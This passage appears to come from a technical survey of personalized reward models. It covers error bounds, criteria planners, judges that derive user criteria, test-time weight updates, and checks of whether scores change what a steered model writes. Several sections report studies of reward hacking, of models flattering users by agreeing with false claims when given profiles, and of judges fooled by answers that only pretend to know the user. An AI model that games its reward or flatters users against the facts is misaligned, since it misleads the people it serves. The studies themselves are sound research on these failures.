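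An inequality that Pitis and colleagues derive helps explain this. Let M(c) be a user's true margin between two answers, where c is a correct description of what the user wants, and let m(c) be the margin the reward model gives under that description. If the model receives a guess g instead, its error satisfies

|M(c) − m(g)| ≤ |M(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make with the correct description, and synthetic training reduces it. The second term is the change in the margin when the guess replaces the correct description. This term is zero for a model that ignores descriptions, because its margin doesn't depend on them. It can grow as a model becomes more responsive, so a wrong description can cause a larger error.

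Synthetic descriptions are also more informative than most real ones. In the reversal data, the description always states or implies the feature that decides between the two answers, while most of a real profile is irrelevant to a given question. A model can learn to prefer the economic answer when a criterion mentions economics without learning what a 45-year-old in a medium-sized town wants from a recipe.

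Hong and colleagues' 2026 results on logged choices suggest the same difficulty. Profiles helped their prompted judges almost only with style, but helped their reward model, which was trained on real choices, with long-term preferences as well. The model may have learned links between profiles and tastes from those choices that nobody had written down. But the comparison isn't a clean test of synthetic training, because the judges had no training on this population.

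Ma and colleagues found in the same year that raw profiles made reward models less accurate, while a model given the user's actual requirements was almost always right. Most of the difficulty with real users may therefore be working out what they want. Synthetic criteria skip this step because they state what is wanted.

A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a reward model on synthetic reversal pairs, then train both on the same logged choices with profiles. A tester would then compare the copies on new users, giving each copy the true profile, a mismatched profile or no profile. If the synthetic pairs help, the copy trained on them should gain more from the true profile, or need fewer real choices to gain as much.

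## Repairing a model that reads the description but does not apply it

A reward model can misjudge what a user wants because it applies a correct description badly, or because the description it was given is wrong. These faults need different repairs, and training on reversal pairs deals mainly with the first. The inequality from Pitis and colleagues that helped explain the Chatbot Arena results separates the two faults.

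### Two sources of error

M(c) is the true margin for a user whose correct description is c, and m(c) is the model's margin when it is given that description. If the model is given a guess g instead, its total error |M(c) − m(g)| is at most the sum of an application error, |M(c) − m(c)|, and a guessing error, |m(c) − m(g)|. The application error remains even when the model has the correct description. The guessing error is how much the model's margin changes when g replaces c. A model that ignores descriptions makes only the application error, which is large for any user whose tastes differ from the model's default preference.

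For the earlier question about interest rates, a user who wants detail might have a true margin of −1.0 for the short answer over the long one. The model with no interaction gave a margin of 0.8 whatever the description. The model with an interaction of 0.6 gave −0.4 for a user described as wanting detail and 2.0 for one described as wanting brevity.

| Model and description | Application error | Guessing error | Total error |
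|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores descriptions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Responds, correct description | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Responds, wrong description | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

For this user, the responsive model has the lower average error only if the guess is right more than half the time. In general, the two terms set an upper limit, because a wrong description can by chance move the margin towards the user's true margin.

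Often several descriptions are plausible, and Pitis and colleagues prove a second version of the bound for that case. The application error becomes an average over the descriptions, weighted by their true probabilities. The guessing error becomes a sum over the descriptions, where the error in each one's estimated probability is multiplied by the size of the model's margin under that description. Misjudging a description's probability therefore adds little to the guessing error if the model scores the answers almost equally under it.

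Developers can shift error between guessing the description and applying it by choosing how specific the descriptions are. At one extreme, the description names the preferred answer, so applying it is trivial but guessing it is as hard as writing the answer. At the other, there is no description, and the model has to predict the preference from the prompt alone. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Their results give this some support, since their own model's accuracy falls from criteria to scenarios to profiles.

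### Turning a user's history into criteria

In Personalized RewardBench, Gemini-3-Flash was almost always right when it had the user's actual requirements, so the application error is small for a strong judge. The benchmark's user profiles contain only earlier posts, and Ma and colleagues left them out of the reward models' input in their main tests. When they added the posts directly to the prompt, general reward models became less accurate than with no profile. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of prompts and answers rather than collections of old posts. The posts also concern other questions, so the model has to infer what they imply for the current one.

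Their repair adds a second model, called a planner. They trained it on LaMP-QA, whose training set contains about 24,000 questions, each with the user's earlier posts and a list of what the user wanted covered. The planner learned to write that list from the question and the posts. At test time, the reward model receives the planner's list instead of the posts. This consistently restored accuracy to about its level without a profile, and often raised it higher.

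The planner never sees the candidate answers, so it can't tailor its list to one of them. But the result doesn't establish that the user's history caused the improvement. The benchmark's answers cover or avoid the items on lists from LaMP-QA, and a planner trained on the same source could learn what those lists usually contain for each kind of question. If a student asks whether to tell a supervisor about being bored, "communication with supervisor" is a fair guess even without the student's earlier posts. Running the planner with another user's posts would show how much of the gain depends on the user's own history.

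The planner may also write lists that are too short. Questions in the training set average about three requirements, compared with about five in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues describe the planner as deliberately simple, so better versions may well help more.

### Fine-tuning with profiles

If the drop comes from a mismatch with training, training with profiles should remove it. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five reward model designs on Chatbot Arena choices, building each on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Arena data had no profiles, so they used Qwen3.5-9B to summarize each user's past questions as a persona. The table shows how much the persona changed accuracy on Personalized RewardBench, averaged over the three subject areas.

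| Design | Change at 3B | Change at 8B | Input to the "without profile" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −1.9 points | +1.9 points | Question, answers and profile context |
| SynthesizeMe | −2.2 | −0.3 | Question, answers and profile context |
| GPO | +2.1 | +1.0 | Question and answers |
| VPL | +1.4 | +2.4 | Not specified |
| PAL | −5.9 | +5.5 | Not specified |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of design and subject area at 8B, but in only 5 at 3B. Ma and colleagues conclude that the value of a profile depends on the base model, and that profiles help more when the base model leaves room for improvement. PAL fits this best. Without the persona, it scored at chance at 8B (49% to 51%), so its large gain only took it to between 52% and 57%.

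The last column complicates the comparison because the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe models labelled "without profile" still received some profile context, so their results measure what a persona summary adds to that context. GPO is the only case where it is clear that one version had user information and the other did not. GPO's changes ranged from −0.8 to +4.7 points, and most were smaller than the roughly 3-point margin of error on a single accuracy figure.

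The personas may also have contained little about what kinds of answers users like, because Qwen3.5-9B wrote them from users' questions, not their preferred answers. Someone's questions show what interests them but are only indirect evidence of whether they like short answers.

### Criteria that a judge writes for itself

A judge can also write its own criteria before scoring, without a separate planner. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek compared judges with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with filtered criteria. To make the filtered set, the researchers had GPT-4o write criteria and score the answers four times per item, then kept the criteria that had led to the correct result.

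| Judge and test | No criteria | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, following instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written criteria barely help but well-chosen ones do. The claim about self-written criteria is true of three of the four rows, though Gemma gained 4.9 points on difficult chat. The gains from filtering are probably too optimistic, because the filter used the correct answers, which a judge wouldn't have in practice. Gemma's filtered criteria also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

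The DeepSeek group then trained a judge to write better criteria. They first fine-tuned it on sampled criteria and critiques that had led to correct scores, then used reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. This judge averaged 69.9% over several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write criteria. The benchmarks test general quality and contain no user profiles, so the results show that a judge can learn to write useful criteria, but not that it can infer the criteria of an individual user.

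When a judge writes criteria with both answers in view, it may choose criteria that justify a verdict it already favours. *RightDiff* (2026) describes this problem and a way to avoid it when generating training data. A teacher model first lists the differences between two answers without judging them. It then writes criteria from the prompt and the list, without seeing the answers, and the criteria must not reveal which answer is preferred. The answers are used again only for scoring, after the criteria are fixed.

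*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) goes further and fixes the criteria once for each user. It condenses a user's history into rules, the conditions that trigger them and counterexamples, and prohibits using length as a stand-in for quality. The history isn't used again during scoring, and only these rules differ between users' scoring prompts, so a tester can run a mismatched-profile test just by swapping two users' rules. But fixing the criteria doesn't ensure that a judge applies them. The judge tested by Bagaria and colleagues had fixed medical criteria and still changed its verdict correctly on only 37.7% of answer pairs.

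### Deriving a user's criteria before scoring

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to work out a user's criteria and apply them in one pass. The judge receives the current question, a sample of the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It writes a persona suited to the situation, derives weighted criteria from it, and scores each answer against them. The same user can therefore get different criteria for a quick question asked while driving and for a casual chat.

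Training had three stages:

1. The model imitated evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers had filtered them by rejection sampling.
2. In reinforcement learning, it had to infer preferences from a few past choices. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict and up to half a point for criteria that covered the user's stated or synthetic preferences, as rated by another language model.
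3. It practised on a growing share of difficult pairs, with a reward only for the verdict.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of real users' choices, drawn from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. All the models are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge, general step-by-step reasoning | 57.1% | 52.6% |
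| Prompted judge, past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted judge, persona and criteria first | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, scoring only with similar users' preferences | 66.9% | 57.7% |

P-GenRM is more accurate than the plain prompted judge by about 16 points on Chatbot Arena and 13 on PRISM, but a scalar model that learned only what this population tends to prefer also beats that judge by 11 points on both sets. Personalization therefore accounts for at most 5.5 points of P-GenRM's gain on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, and some of that may come from the difference in form between P-GenRM and the scalar model.

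The last row is stronger evidence that P-GenRM uses information about the individual. Zhang and colleagues grouped users with similar inferred preferences, then averaged eight scores based on the preferences of other people in the user's group and none on the user's own. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM, even though averaging several scores usually helps. This amounts to a mismatched-profile test in which the substituted profiles are fairly similar to the user's. Other users' preferences did help as a supplement, since combining 16 scores based on the user's own preferences with 8 based on similar users' raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

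The reward for covering stated preferences made little difference. Without the third stage, removing this reward lowered accuracy by about 1 point on each set, while removing the reward for a correct verdict lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

In an experiment on part of PRISM, o3 judged pairs of answers correctly 62.4% of the time with no user information. Accuracy rose to 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how an AI should answer, and to 64.0% with a persona inferred from the user's past choices. Combining the persona, the instructions and the user's own weights for qualities such as factuality raised it to 66.2%. In Personalized RewardBench, by contrast, the requirements determined the better answer in nearly every pair. The gains on PRISM may be small because real users' stated preferences leave out much of what drives their choices, or because o3 applies them poorly. Asking people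 to choose between the answers using only another user's statements would help distinguish these explanations.

### More reasoning and direct comparison

General instructions to reason step by step improved the prompted Llama judge above by less than 1 point. Writing a persona and criteria first added 3.7 and 2.1 points over using past choices alone, though part of that gain may come from stated preferences. The content of a judge's reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

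In *UXBench Pro*, too, more reasoning effort did almost nothing, on average, to help judges use a profile. Across the four judges that Hong and colleagues tested, adding the profile improved accuracy by an average of 1.3 points at low effort and 1.4 at high effort. With the profile in the prompt, more effort raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy from 59.4% to 64.0%, but lowered Hunyuan-3's from 66.3% to 62.1% and Gemini-3.1-pro's from 62.3% to 58.9%.

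Changing the model from scalar to pairwise had a much larger effect. Before either model had a profile, the pairwise one scored 17 points higher overall, and it led on every kind of preference in the benchmark. Its lead was 17.5 points for the user's present state, 19.5 each for underlying needs and long-term preferences, and 13 for style.

These models differed in two ways. The pairwise model takes both answers as input together, and it produces its judgment through a language model's output instead of an added scoring layer. Hong and colleagues trained a model that shares only the second feature, but they trained it on likes and dislikes instead of paired choices, so its 52.8% accuracy doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

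A pairwise model is sensible for predicting users' choices, but it doesn't repair a failure to apply descriptions, because its advantage in prediction appeared when no descriptions were given. It also takes more computation, since comparing 16 answers with each other in both orders requires 240 judgments, while a scalar model needs 16 scores.

### Writing past choices into the model's weights

Wang and colleagues found in a label-swapping test that models used the text of a user's past choices but largely failed to track which answers the user had preferred. Their repair, a form of test-time training, takes the choices out of the prompt and uses them to adjust a small part of the model for each user.

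The adjusted part is a matrix in some of the network's layers, which converts an internal list of numbers into the layer's output. The method has four steps:

1. The model processes the chosen and the rejected answer from a past comparison separately. At each selected layer, it records the list of numbers for the final token of each answer. Call these lists k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one.
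2. It updates the matrix W with the difference between them: W becomes W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. Here η sets the size of the step, and v is a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score.
3. It repeats this for each of the user's past comparisons, of which there were four in the experiments.
4. It scores new answers with the adjusted matrix, which it applies only at the final token of each answer. The past comparisons are no longer in the prompt.

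Wang and colleagues first trained the whole model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on new pairs scored with adjusted matrices, so the model learned internal representations that make these updates useful.

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so subtracting k⁻ from k⁺ should remove much of what they share, including the topic, and leave mostly what distinguishes the preferred answer. This makes it harder for the model to rely on which questions the user asked, the shortcut Wang and colleagues suspected in the original models.

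The effect on a new pair of answers A and B follows from the update. If w stands for the weights that produce the score, the margin of A over B changes by

Δ = η (w · v) × the sum over past comparisons of (k⁺ − k⁻) · (kA − kB).

When w · v is positive, A gains on B if A differs from B in the same way that the user's chosen answers differed from the rejected ones. Swapping the labels exchanges k⁺ and k⁻ in every comparison, so each difference changes sign, and so does Δ. A margin of m₀ before the update becomes m₀ + Δ with the true labels and m₀ − Δ with the reversed ones.

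Here m₀ is the default and Δ is the effect from the earlier split, so the verdict changes only if Δ outweighs m₀. The proof guarantees that the margin moves in the opposite direction, but not that it moves far enough to change the verdict.

The proof also covers only one network block and a complete reversal of the labels. The real model adjusts several layers, and some test histories had only some of their labels swapped. Even so, the average flip rate was 77.81%, compared with 14.05% when the choices were in the prompt.

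Accuracy on new pairs improved too. For the Qwen model, it rose from 53.3% to 75.4% on UF-P-2, from 60.5% to 64.0% on UF-P-4 and from 51.1% to 61.3% on PersonalLLM. The largest gain was on UF-P-2, which has only two types of user, so a few past choices may be enough to tell which type someone is. On UF-P-4, which has four types, the gain was 3.5 points.

The details of the update matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the update with one designed for predicting text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%, about chance. Updating at every token instead of once per answer gave 59.5%. Putting the past comparisons back into the prompt alongside the adjusted matrix changed accuracy by less than half a point on each dataset, so the matrix seems to have captured what the model could use from them.

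The method is also fast because the updates need only multiplication and addition. It scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the user's past choices in its prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning for each user. Its main limits are that it was tested on simulated users and models with at most about 1 billion parameters, and that it needs past choices. A written profile has no chosen and rejected answers, so a developer would first have to turn it into example comparisons.

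### Which repair to try first

The easiest useful step is to write correct criteria by hand for a sample of reversal pairs and check whether the model applies them. If it does, its application error is small, and more training on synthetic descriptions will probably do little. If it doesn't, a planner won't help, because the model would also fail to apply the planner's criteria.

| Test result | Repair to try first |
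|---|---|
| Verdicts change when the order of the answers changes | Average over both orders, then repeat the tests |
| The model fails even with correct, explicit criteria | Train on reversal pairs |
| Margins shift the right way but verdicts rarely change | Train on reversal pairs, with some ordinary comparisons to preserve a useful default |
| The model follows criteria but not profiles or histories | Use a planner, or a judge trained to derive criteria before scoring |
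| Swapping the labels on past choices changes few verdicts | Use test-time training, or convert the choices into written criteria |
| The model follows profiles but predicts real choices no better | Collect more informative descriptions or more past choices |

Profiles inferred from more past choices are more reliable as well as more accurate. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer profiles from two choices, the estimated error in average accuracy was 4.8 points, because accuracy depended heavily on which two choices the model was given. With 32 choices, the error was 1.0 point.

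Switching to a pairwise model is worth considering whenever accuracy is the main concern, whatever the diagnosis. Increasing reasoning effort is one of the last repairs to try, and a developer should check how it affects the particular judge.

After any repair, the developer should repeat the test that revealed the fault. For a planner, the test is to give it another user's history and check that accuracy falls. If accuracy stays the same, the planner has learned what people generally want from answers to such questions, and the reward model is still not personalized.

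## Checking that a responsive score changes what the steered model writes

A reward model can pass every test on answer pairs and still make little difference to what a chatbot writes for different people. Test pairs usually differ clearly in the feature that the description names. In use, the reward model compares answers that one language model wrote to the same prompt, and these may be very similar. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to the question about interest rates, all about 150 words long. Even a reward model that reliably ranks 50-word answers above 500-word ones for a user who wants brevity cannot pick a much shorter answer from this set.

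Best-of-N sampling only needs answers ranked in the right order, so tiny margins are enough, but reinforcement learning also needs margins of a reasonable size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the answers a language model is likely to write. This variance equals half the average squared margin between two such answers. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one that has larger margins.

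A description that adds the same amount to every score does not change this variance. If a description only slightly changes the score differences between likely answers, training will mostly improve general quality.

### Ranking accuracy and policy accuracy

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's accuracy on pairs predicts how well it steers a model's writing. The personalized reward models in the study learn a few parameters for each user from past choices, so the results apply to text-conditioned models only by analogy.

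They steered with reward-guided decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | x, y so far) + λ r(v | x, y so far),

where π is the language model's probability, r is the reward model's score and λ sets the weight of the reward. Developers like this method because they don't have to train a separate language model for every user.

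Policy accuracy uses the same formula on existing answers. It is the fraction of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher combined score, summed over each answer's tokens. The table compares it with ordinary pairwise accuracy on the Reddit summaries, using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Personalized | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
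| LoRE | yes | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | yes | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | yes | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global | no | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | yes | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | yes | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | no | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global-V2 | no | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| None (language model alone) | – | – | 64.6% |

Rezk and colleagues compare the two measures using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.31 with their smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the two larger ones. LoRE accounts for much of the agreement. Among the other seven methods in the table, the two measures put 16 of the 21 pairs in opposite orders.

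With only eight methods, a τ near zero has a standard error of about 0.29, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But a developer who couldn't use LoRE and chose the next most accurate reward model would have gotten the second-worst policy accuracy.

Only LoRE did better than the language model alone. That comparison may be unfair to the others, because the formula for the language model alone divides by answer length and the formula for guided decoding does not. Summing log-probabilities favours short answers, which could explain part of the drop.

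On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. The personalized reward models had learned little about individual users' preferences that could carry over to the steered model's output. On the full test set, the best of them reached 62.7% pairwise accuracy, below the 64.5% reached by a single reward model shared by all users.

### What guidance did to the text

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers. To test new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a language model writes a title for a researcher's abstract. They compared each generated title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Some results for a 7-billion-parameter language model follow.

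| Method | Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRE differed by 19 points in accuracy but led to equally good titles. Across four sizes of language model, τ between pairwise accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.11 to −0.15. Rezk and colleagues suggest the negative values are a sign of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without producing what people want. With so few methods compared, though, these values are indistinguishable from zero.

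A simpler explanation for the near-identical results may be that the reward term rarely changed which token the method picked, in which case the reward model's accuracy could hardly matter. Running the decoder with λ set to zero would test this. Pref-LaMP's pairs are also a weak test of personal taste, because the rejected title comes from a different paper with a similar abstract. A reward model can reject that title for not fitting the abstract, which is probably how the shared model reached 85%.

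The best method at this size put retrieved examples of the user's past choices into the language model's prompt and used no reward model. It was also the best with a 3-billion-parameter model, but not with the two smaller ones. Developers should include this baseline, because a responsive reward model is of little use if the language model does better with the same information in its prompt.

The study also shows why the reward model that guides the text shouldn't be used to evaluate it. GenARM's reward model scored guided titles higher than unguided ones at least 99.8% of the time, but the guided titles had slightly worse ROUGE-1 scores at three of the four sizes.

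### Choosing one answer from 64

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which shares three authors with Personalized RewardBench, tested selection more directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt in nine datasets. Four general reward models then picked the best, with the user's profile in their input. An oracle set the largest possible gain by picking the answer that overlapped most with a reference text for that user.

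The best reward model captured 23% of that gain on one dataset and 2% to 11% on five others. On the three sets of questions that call for long answers, its choice was no better than a single random answer. (The references for those three sets are the preferred answers from Personalized RewardBench, which a language model wrote, so they are weaker evidence of what users want.)

The oracle's gain is too high a standard, because some of the overlap with any one text is luck. ROUGE-L and BLEU, two measures of overlap, agreed on the best of the 64 answers in only 12% to 37% of cases. A fairer standard is an 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on each dataset, which captured 22% to 70% of the gain. The general models fell well short of even that standard.

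Even when selection succeeded, it did not depend on who the user was. On three recommendation datasets, Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave each trained selector another user's parameters or examples, and ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. They explain that the language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so all of them suited the user to some degree and differed only in general ways. Janus-RM's best-of-64 result has the same weakness. A test of whether a reward model responds to a description needs candidates from a model that hasn't seen that description.

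### The downstream evidence of Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench reliably predicts how well it will steer a language model. They used six scalar reward models to steer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, first by choosing the best of 16 answers and then by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored the answers against each user's actual requirements. Without steering, the average score was 0.136.

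| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between accuracy and downstream score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older personalized benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. With six models, a random ordering would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time and at least 0.37 about 25%. The least accurate model, which was not far above chance, came second in both tests.

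Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area. That makes the figures precise, but the correlation still depends on only six models. They also report a much higher value, above 0.91, on a measure that mostly weights the top of the ranking. InternLM2 7B came first every time, and a random ranking would put the right model first one time in six.

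The reinforcement learning results are also erratic. After training with InternLM2 20B, the scores for arts and society questions fell from 0.123 and 0.138 to below 0.01. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which makes such collapses more likely.

The reward models never saw the users' profiles, so the experiment tests only whether a reward model whose default preference happens to match many users' requirements will pick answers that meet them. It can't show whether a score that responds to a description changes what the steered model writes.

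### When the description gets too much weight

A reward model can also respond too strongly to the description. Suppose it prefers a correct long answer to a wrong short one by a margin of 2.0, and a request for brevity reduces the margin to 1.4. If training makes the effect of the description four times as large, the margin becomes −0.4 and the model scores the wrong answer higher.

Dong and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. On two synthetic datasets, it became much better at predicting those choices but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. On the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agree, it changed little.

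These models had no written description to follow, and ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning could explain part of the loss. Fine-tuning on an equal number of choices from mixed users would show how much. A text-conditioned model may be easier to protect from this loss. Pitis and colleagues mixed ordinary comparisons into their training and saw no loss on a general test, although they ran that test without descriptions. A more demanding test would add a user profile to every safety and reasoning item and check whether accuracy falls.

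A judge can cause harm even when it applies a description faithfully. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus turn values such as supportiveness into grading criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded the value, and again with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

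They then measured how often the trained models went along with claims they should have challenged. The rate averaged 39.9% when the judge rewarded the value, 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Rewarding the value produced a higher rate than rewarding the opposite for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness (6.0 points), and the average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. This is direct evidence that a judge's response to its description affects what the trained model writes. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and when they tested 20 random values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

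Most of the evidence on flattery with user profiles concerns the models that write answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, while a mismatched profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed clearly faulty positions more often when given a profile. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalized answers were usually more validating, but on one task personalization made eight of nine models less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem.

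Judges have related weaknesses. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a language model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge of personalization still scored its answers higher than generic ones. Stereotypes are another risk. Occhipinti and colleagues, whose judges overreacted to demographic profiles, cite earlier work in which personas triggered stereotypes and made models less accurate for some groups.

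*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's feedback may amplify extreme preferences and be easier to game. It suggests pairing such a model with a shared safety model that filters the output.

### An end-to-end check

A developer can test the whole chain with two opposed descriptions:

1. Choose about 200 prompts, and write two reasonable descriptions for each that call for different answers.
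2. Have the language model write 16 answers to each prompt without seeing either description.
3. Have the reward model pick the best answer under one description, then pick again from the same 16 under the other.
4. Show the two picks in random order to a separate evaluator, which matches each answer to a description. If both picks are the same answer, count half a point.

A reward model that ignores descriptions picks the same answer twice and scores exactly 50%. If s is the share of prompts with identical picks and m is the evaluator's success rate on the rest, the score is

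s/2 + m(1 − s).

Suppose the picks are identical on 80 of 200 prompts, and the evaluator matches 102 of the other 120 correctly. Counting half of the 80 as correct, the score is (40 + 102)/200, or 71%.

A low score may be caused by the candidate answers rather than the reward model. To check, the developer can have the evaluator choose from the same 16 answers under each description, then have people match those picks to the descriptions. If they can't, the pool doesn't contain suitable answers, so no reward model could have found them. The developer can also give each description directly to the language model and score its answers in the same way, because that may work better than selection.

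For reinforcement learning, the developer would train with one of the two descriptions, chosen at random, in each prompt, then have the trained model answer new prompts under both. The developer also needs to run this test on the starting model, since it may already follow descriptions in its prompt.

The evaluator should be a different model from the one that selected the answers, and it has to see the descriptions. If it doesn't see them, it may favour answers not tailored to anyone, as Hong and colleagues' reward model did without the profile. The evaluator should also be accurate on answers like those in the test. Ma and colleagues' judge almost always agreed with people on their benchmark's pairs, but the answers in those pairs differ sharply. Even the rejected answers scored 0.39 on average, while the best-of-16 answers scored about 0.2. If the scales are the same, the best-of-16 answers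 were well outside the range where Ma and colleagues had checked the judge.

Spohn and colleagues reduce the evaluator's bias in two ways. Their judge answers narrow questions, such as how elaborate an answer is, instead of rating how well it suits a person. They also randomize which kind of user prefers which style, so a user who writes enthusiastically might want persuasive answers in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next. A judge's bias toward persuasive text then raises the score as often as it lowers it, and they prove that a writer that ignores the user has an expected score of zero, whatever the judge's biases. In the two-description check, the developer can get a similar effect by asking which of the two picks is longer or more technical and comparing the answer with what the descriptions specify.

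When the descriptions are user profiles, the users themselves can replace the evaluator. Each user sees one answer picked under their own profile and one picked under the profile of someone with similar interests but different tastes, without knowing which is which. If users choose the answer picked under their own profile no more than half the time, the reward model may be responding to the profile, but not in a way that serves them.

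The check should also include prompts with one correct answer. Spohn and colleagues found that style instructions lowered Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 81.0% to 74.8%, even when the instructions matched what the user wanted. The developer should compare the accuracy of the answers selected with each description to that of the answers selected without one. If the answers selected for a user who wants brevity are wrong more often than those selected without a description, the description has too much weight.
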